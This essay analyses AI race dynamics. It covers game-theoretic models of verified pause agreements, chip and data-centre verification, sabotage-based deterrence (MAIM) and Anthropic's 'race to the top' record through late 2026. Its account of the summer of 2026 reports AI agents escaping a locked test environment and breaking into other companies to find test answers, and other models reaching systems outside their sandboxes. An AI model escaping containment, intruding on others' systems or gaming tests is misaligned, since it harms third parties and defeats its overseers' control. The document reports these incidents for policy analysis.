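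Suppose A and B agree to hold back in the basic game, and A will start racing if it discovers in time that B is cheating. B then earns 4 if it cheats successfully and 1 if A catches it. If A catches cheating with probability *q*, B expects 4 − 3*q* from cheating and 3 from complying, so B does better by complying when *q* is above one third. B also has reason to believe that A would respond, because once B is racing, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

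### From evidence to response

The value of *q* depends first on what inspectors can observe. They cannot see an AI system's abilities from outside a building, so most proposals have them track chips and data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements built around a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must account for all computing power above this threshold. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether large numbers of consumer chips could be used to cheat.

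Speed matters as much as accuracy, because a cheat may keep any lead it builds before its rival notices, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. The rival must detect the violation and respond before the cheat can gain a decisive position.

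Inspectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose that when B complies, there is a probability *f* that A wrongly concludes B is cheating, and both then race. Compliance is now worth 3 − 2*f* to B, so B complies only if 3*q* − 2*f* is above 1. If *f* is 10 percent, *q* must exceed 40 percent. A could catch more cheating by acting on weaker evidence, but the added false alarms could undo the agreement. If *q* rose from 45 to 60 percent and *f* rose from 10 to 45 percent, 3*q* − 2*f* would fall from 1.15 to 0.9, and B would no longer comply.

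### An agreement that runs out of time

Gan applies this reasoning to a leading country and a follower six months behind it. They are considering a pause in which both would stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both advance. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, so a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. The leader's payoff comes first:

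| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and both countries pay for it in advance if the follower accepts. If one country then cheats, monitoring produces findings at random times, averaging *m* per month. Gan assumes that findings are always true and public. If a finding comes within the response window of *w* months, the other country can restart its own programme, and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

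The agreement must deter cheating and leave each country better off than racing. Deterrence requires at least a 32 percent chance of a finding in time, because at that chance cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 from complying. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing before monitoring is counted, and monitoring that produces *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will therefore accept more than 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months. At that rate, it takes 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of a finding. If the response window is shorter than this, the monitoring needed to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

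The window is initially 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader paused. This is twice the follower's six-month lag because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader's advances, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. With a 12-month window, monitoring that would produce one finding every 31 months is enough.

However, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

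| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the inspectors are as good as at the start. For the same reason, a fixed standard of ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan's test is demanding for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause by the United States and China.

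The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
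| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Shared safety research extends the agreement because it makes a mutual pause safer and so more valuable. Closely matched rivals have a harder time sustaining an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. The agreement then lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is decisive, but never begins if a six-month lead is enough.

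The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the underlying simulation a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the 18.9-month figure, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. In the model, the window would stop shrinking if the pause also froze each country's stock of chips.

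Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than stopping it. With just enough monitoring to remove the incentive to cheat, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause. That much monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A government that suspects its rival of acting recklessly, or of valuing victory more than is assumed in the model, may therefore find the lower level of monitoring unacceptable.

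### Which checks exist

Verifying an agreement on AI involves two tasks, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors must confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The available methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Status |
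|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now, but not continuous |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Long established; hard for third parties to check |
| Video inspections of data centres | Relatively established |
| Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers | New |
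| Security features inside chips | Some versions common; use for verification still has unsolved problems |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Proposed |
| Sensors that compare power use with declared work | Proposed |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often make up for missing technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends trying out checks on exported chips first, since the same methods could later support a wider agreement. Recording devices are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, offers a schematic design for one.

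The verification methods that are ready now either risk exposing secrets or can't be relied on to catch violations. An inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy an AI model or where to attack a data centre. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare for this reason, and acknowledges that the paper's model omits this risk. A whistleblower programme reveals less, but Baker and colleagues note that it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Chips and recording devices could in principle confirm compliance without exposing the AI models, but Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around these technologies until much more research is done.

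A country can also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a violation, as inspectors do under nuclear agreements. Even perfect verification would show only that a country is obeying the rule, and a country that obeys a limit on the computing power used to train a model, for instance, could still train an unsafe one.

### Threatening to stop a rival's project

In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating responds by racing. A harsher response is to attack the rival's project, which lowers the payoff from racing without requiring the rival's agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a strategy of this kind, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended it against its critics.

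The paper starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Rivals could not trust its promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They therefore have strong reasons to disable such a project before it succeeds, and the paper argues that today's large data centres and fragile supply chains make this possible. An "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" would be "met with preventive sabotage", and states that expected this would not make the bid.

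The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe states will drift towards it anyway, and they want to make it less dangerous. They recommend that states discuss which projects they would find intolerable, begin with limited measures before escalating, avoid defending their data centres so heavily that they alarm rivals, and develop ways to verify what the others are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja present the arrangement as a way to gain some years to build a more verifiable one.

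In the basic game, if successful sabotage would cut the payoff of a state that races alone from 4 to 0, that state does better to hold back when sabotage has more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. If dominance is worth 20 instead of 4, the chance must be above 85 percent. When the prize is large enough to justify sabotage, it is also large enough to justify racing at a high risk of being sabotaged.

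In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than end it. In the simulated crises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this never halted AI development. These exercises are weak evidence because there were few of them and the players were guessing at the effects of sabotage. But if sabotage can only delay a project, a state may have to threaten wider attacks to deter a determined rival. That would replace deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds and is usually more likely to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* warns of a similar shift if AI projects become well protected against covert interference.

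Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But protection is ambiguous evidence of racing, because a state that only feared an attack would also want it.

### What a rival can see, and where the line lies

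A state can deter a rival's actions only if it can detect them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to AI progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose performance and low cost surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A state might miss such an advance and respond too late, or mistake ordinary construction for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

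False alarms are especially dangerous when real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and that an intelligence service recognises 90 percent of them but also raises an alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if every alarm leads to an attack, about two-thirds of the attacks will hit harmless projects. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be attacked whether or not it races has less reason to hold back.

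Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than their proposal. In their view, states with poor information would attack early even if nobody had suggested a deterrence system, and openness would make them less likely to do so. Abecassis finds this circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

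Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, worry that a state could advance in steps too small to justify one, a tactic called salami slicing. A nuclear launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. They expect the move from that point to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. Abecassis thinks that move could happen much faster, and that automation will increase so smoothly that nobody will be able to tell when a state has crossed the line. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but limiting them would also delay useful AI.

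In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This example supports drawing a vague line against a drastic act that states rarely attempt. It gives less support for a vague line on AI research, because companies do that research every day and have strong commercial reasons to speed it up.

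### When a threat is really a warning

Drexler takes from Schelling a distinction between threats and warnings, which helps to judge whether a rival would believe any of this. In Schelling's words, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes*, the credibility of a declared response depends on whether the state would still have "an incentive to carry it out" when the time came.

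By this test, the response in Gan's game is a warning, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. But if racing is dangerous enough, as in the simulation's figures, where a race causes a catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Restarting becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

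Hendrycks and his co-authors describe sabotage as something that threatened states will do anyway, so announcing it would be a warning. Their critics think it would often be a threat that a state might choose not to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a rival might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

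The disagreement depends on how likely a state thinks it is that a rival's project will lead to dominance. Suppose the state would lose 100 if the rival dominated it and 200 in a war. If it thinks the project has a 50 percent chance of leading to dominance and sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, sabotage avoids an expected loss of 25. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the risk of it causing a war is below 12.5 percent. If the state puts the chance of dominance at 10 percent, the limit falls to 2.5 percent. Whether a government's threat of sabotage is a bluff could therefore depend on whether it expects to be dominated.

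In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that sabotage or the fear of it will delay American AI development by at least six months. This figure combines a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will take effective action, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. These are personal judgements, and each side's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Delaney adds that even if a system of deterrence emerged, whether it lasted would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise feel pressure to cheat first.

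Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways a state can try to make a threat more believable: reducing its own freedom of action, changing its future payoffs, and manipulating risk. For example, a government could commit itself to an automatic response, but it would then be unable to stop after a false alarm. Starting with limited measures, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, is a way of manipulating risk. Each step is limited enough to be believable and raises the chance of something worse. It also gives both sides time to negotiate, if they can keep control of the process. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, feared that they could not, and that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

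Mazarr argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, and that the proposal reverses this. Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks less useful by dispersing and protecting the facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prioritizes resilience, whatever course AI development takes.

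Mazarr's case depends on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one state control over the rest. If that is right, threats of sabotage add danger without preventing much. If a small lead could instead grow into dominance within months, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep. Under either assumption, resilience also makes arms control harder, because inspectors have more difficulty finding and counting facilities that are hidden or dispersed to survive an attack.

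## Leading by example: the record of AI companies

An AI company can't fine or inspect its rivals, but it can adopt a safer practice and hope that they lose something if they don't follow. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic and its competitors have made enough dated promises since then to test whether one company can change the others' incentives.

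### How one company's practice could spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and relying on "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes without doing the research themselves. Engineers who care about a practice may join Anthropic because of it, and some customers may choose Anthropic for the same reason. Its published risk analyses can also help legislators and the public oversee the whole industry.

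Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them. Rivals may then overestimate how much engineers care, but that would still push them towards the practice.

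Suppose two AI companies compete for a group of engineers worth 3 in total. The engineers join whichever company has adopted a certain safety practice, and split evenly if both have adopted it or neither has. The practice costs a company 1. The payoffs are:

| | B adopts the practice | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the practice** | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

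Adopting the practice is the dominant strategy, because it earns A 2 instead of 1.5 if B has not adopted it, and 0.5 instead of 0 if B has. Like the basic game, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since both companies would be better off if neither adopted the practice. But in this game, the public benefits from the companies' inability to cooperate to avoid it.

The pressure works only if the practice costs less than 1.5, half of what the engineers are worth. If it costs 2, neither company adopts it, however strongly the engineers feel. A company also loses nothing by ignoring the practice if its applicants and customers don't care about it. On this reasoning, publishing a document or admitting outside evaluators could spread by example, but slowing down probably could not, because a company that slowed down might lose its place in the race.

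### The 2023 safety framework

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework of safeguards that were to become stricter as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

The order in which companies published their safety frameworks fits the race-to-the-top theory, but governments were also asking for them. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul. There, 16 companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks in time for a third summit, in Paris. Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit opened. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues that the frameworks may resemble each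 other because the companies faced similar regulatory pressure, and that this makes the race to the top hard to disprove.

For Meta, the deadline is the better explanation, since Anthropic's example had been available for 17 months and Meta acted in the final week. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because its framework came within three months of both Anthropic's publication and the Bletchley summit. Anthropic may also have influenced Meta indirectly, by giving governments a working example of what to ask for.

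That indirect route later became law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, whether or not their engineers care. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Calvin objects that Anthropic then wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

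### Dropping the promise to pause

The 2023 policy also included an expensive promise to pause development if Anthropic's models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 the company dropped this promise in the third version of the policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and then grades itself against. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if another company has done so first.

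Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race. A player in the basic game who expects the other side to race would reason the same way. This reasoning is sound if the real payoffs are similar to the game's, but it means that Anthropic changed its policy in response to the other companies' behaviour, when the theory was that they would follow its example.

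Anthropic also had much more to lose from a pause by the time it dropped the promise. According to Tech Trenches, investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion in the month it dropped it. The article does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change, and the timing alone could not show that it did.

A company can influence its rivals by dropping a commitment as well as by making one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. OpenAI's policy still includes a pledge to pause development at a "critical" level of risk, so at least one rival had a similar promise on paper after Anthropic withdrew its own.

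### The summer of 2026

Anthropic had meanwhile shown a different kind of restraint by delaying a general release. Amodei says that the company had models of the Claude Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He estimates that the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a several-month lead.

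OpenAI also released a model in stages that summer, because the American government forced it to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic's disclosure of what Mythos could do brought the government into this role. Anthropic's example may therefore have mattered here too, but through regulators, who also made Anthropic suspend two of its own models for several weeks.

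In June, Anthropic also became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. That month, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous releases, in an essay covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

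A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from doing so alone.

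The statement was direct advocacy for landscape-shaping, and it is also evidence of what people inside rival companies believed. But signing required little of the signatories, and neither the text nor Amodei's answer at the World Economic Forum settles whether the companies would keep to a slowdown that nobody could enforce.

The break-in probably explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had led the company to pause its own training. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so its leaders were not just responding to pressure from staff. Anthropic's call in June could have helped prompt the statement, but the employees who signed had all just learned of the same alarming event.

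### The September essay and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that recursive self-improvement, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown agents acting as a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

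His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

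Anthropic promised to take the first step, admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. It made the remaining steps, including slowing down, depend on coordination, because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind but may not be able to slow down alone.

Altman replied the same day that access for evaluators was a great idea and that OpenAI "will do the same". No rival had matched an Anthropic promise so quickly. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay, but only Altman made the same promise among the rival leaders whose replies The Indian Express collected. Hassabis pointed to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely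 to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

OpenAI had been moving in this direction before the essay appeared. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had endorsed outside assessments. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* later reported that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, had each placed a researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI had also paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for more than two weeks. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company in recent weeks.

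OpenAI was therefore already interested in outside scrutiny before Anthropic's essay, though the essay may have raised the standard. In June, METR (2026) had disclosed that its published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. During the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the visitors on site, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report. "Employee-like access" was a much larger promise. OpenAI would have looked less careful than its closest rival if it had refused, which is how the race to the top is supposed to work. But the argument itself or the July break-in may also have persuaded Altman.

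### What the companies had delivered by early December

The main promises had reached very different stages:

| Promise or proposal | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 |
| Anthropic will give evaluators employee-like access | 12 September 2026 | Six METR staff received access in October |
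| OpenAI will do the same | 12 September 2026 | OpenAI agreed to four narrower projects in November |
| Six companies will use outside auditors | 29 September 2026 | The deadline for hiring them is 31 December |
| Companies will agree on limits to the pace of progress | Proposed on 12 September 2026 | Still a proposal |

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

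METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes access to office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data and legally privileged information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

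METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish. The arrangement has begun to produce results, since METR lists an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. It also extended earlier work in which, according to METR, a staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. That project was published in March 2026.

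OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months. For its first project, which lasts six weeks, Transluce cannot report publicly on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine misbehaviour during one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's first step.

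Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had promised much more.

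This is the clearest case in the record of a rival matching a promise, and it shows that delivery can fall well short of what was promised. OpenAI got credit as soon as Altman made the announcement, while most outsiders would find it hard to tell full access from a short pilot. thezvi judges that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has provided everything that "employee-like access" implies, because even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect.

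On 29 September, after the White House became involved, the remaining companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

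Anthropic's proposal came before the accord's similar request, so the company's example may have influenced that request. But it took a shared alarm and a president's invitation to get Meta and SpaceX to sign, much as it had taken an international summit to get Meta to produce a framework.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic has to compete with its rivals to set an example they care about. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension", because leading makes the race to the top work better but also accelerates the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which critics take as a reason not to lead. thezvi describes Anthropic as running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. If the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate, the gains in safety do not justify the acceleration.

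The dispute is over whether Anthropic's example reduces the risk of a disaster by more than its strategy raises it by bringing dangerous systems forward. As a rough illustration, suppose the example lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points across the industry, and each lost year of safety research raises it by 11 points, the figure Kapelko uses. The strategy then does more harm than good if it brings dangerous systems forward by more than about five and a half months. Nobody has measured either effect. Dubach suggests comparing how quickly rivals adopt new safety practices with how quickly they match new capabilities, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster.

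On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists among the statement's supporters the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and of Musk's company xAI. Some supporters wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win the trust of investors, employees and the public while it retreated from its commitments and pursued self-improving AI. The company had told prospective investors of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps build the next.

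The statement came the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the timing was either deliberate pressure or a coincidence that helped the critics. Either way, the statement attacked Anthropic's reputation for safety, on which the race to the top depends. If recruits and customers stop believing that Anthropic is safer, its rivals have less reason to match it. Criticism of this kind gives Anthropic a reason to keep its promises, but it may also lead other companies to promise less, because a company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking that promise.

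Calvin had made a similar case in October. His complaints included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". In a reply that thezvi reprints in full, Amodei concedes that some of these were mistakes but treats the spending as ordinary business that predates the call for pacing. He then lists choices that he says hurt Anthropic far more than Calvin's examples helped it. Besides the Mythos delay, they include its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, its support for controls on chip exports to China, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its strict filters against biological weapons.

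These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. They are weaker evidence for the race to the top, which requires rivals to follow, and two of them are evidence against it. Amodei writes that the biological filters block so much legitimate research that competitors "sell against us" by advertising looser ones, so customers reward the less careful company. He also believes that no other leading AI company has yet followed Anthropic in refusing sales to Chinese-controlled firms. Both cases fit the earlier calculation, in which a practice spreads only if it costs less than the business or talent it attracts is worth.

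### Companies that write their own rules

Even a strong incentive to look careful may not influence the least careful company, and that company alone could cause a disaster. Anthropic does not dispute this. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He reports that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

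Critics reply that a company that helps write the law will write it to suit itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, compared the companies asking for an exemption from competition law to a cartel. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies that wanted to slow down did not simply do so. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), other observers said that both firms wanted public favour, and terms of their own choosing, before they sold shares. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

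The basic game is enough to answer Sacks's question, but the cartel objection is harder to dismiss. An agreement to limit progress would protect the leading companies from being overtaken as well as protecting the public, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was behind it. But the race to the top doesn't require companies to have pure motives. A rule that serves Anthropic's interests can still reduce the danger, so it makes more sense to examine what the rule does than why Anthropic supports it.

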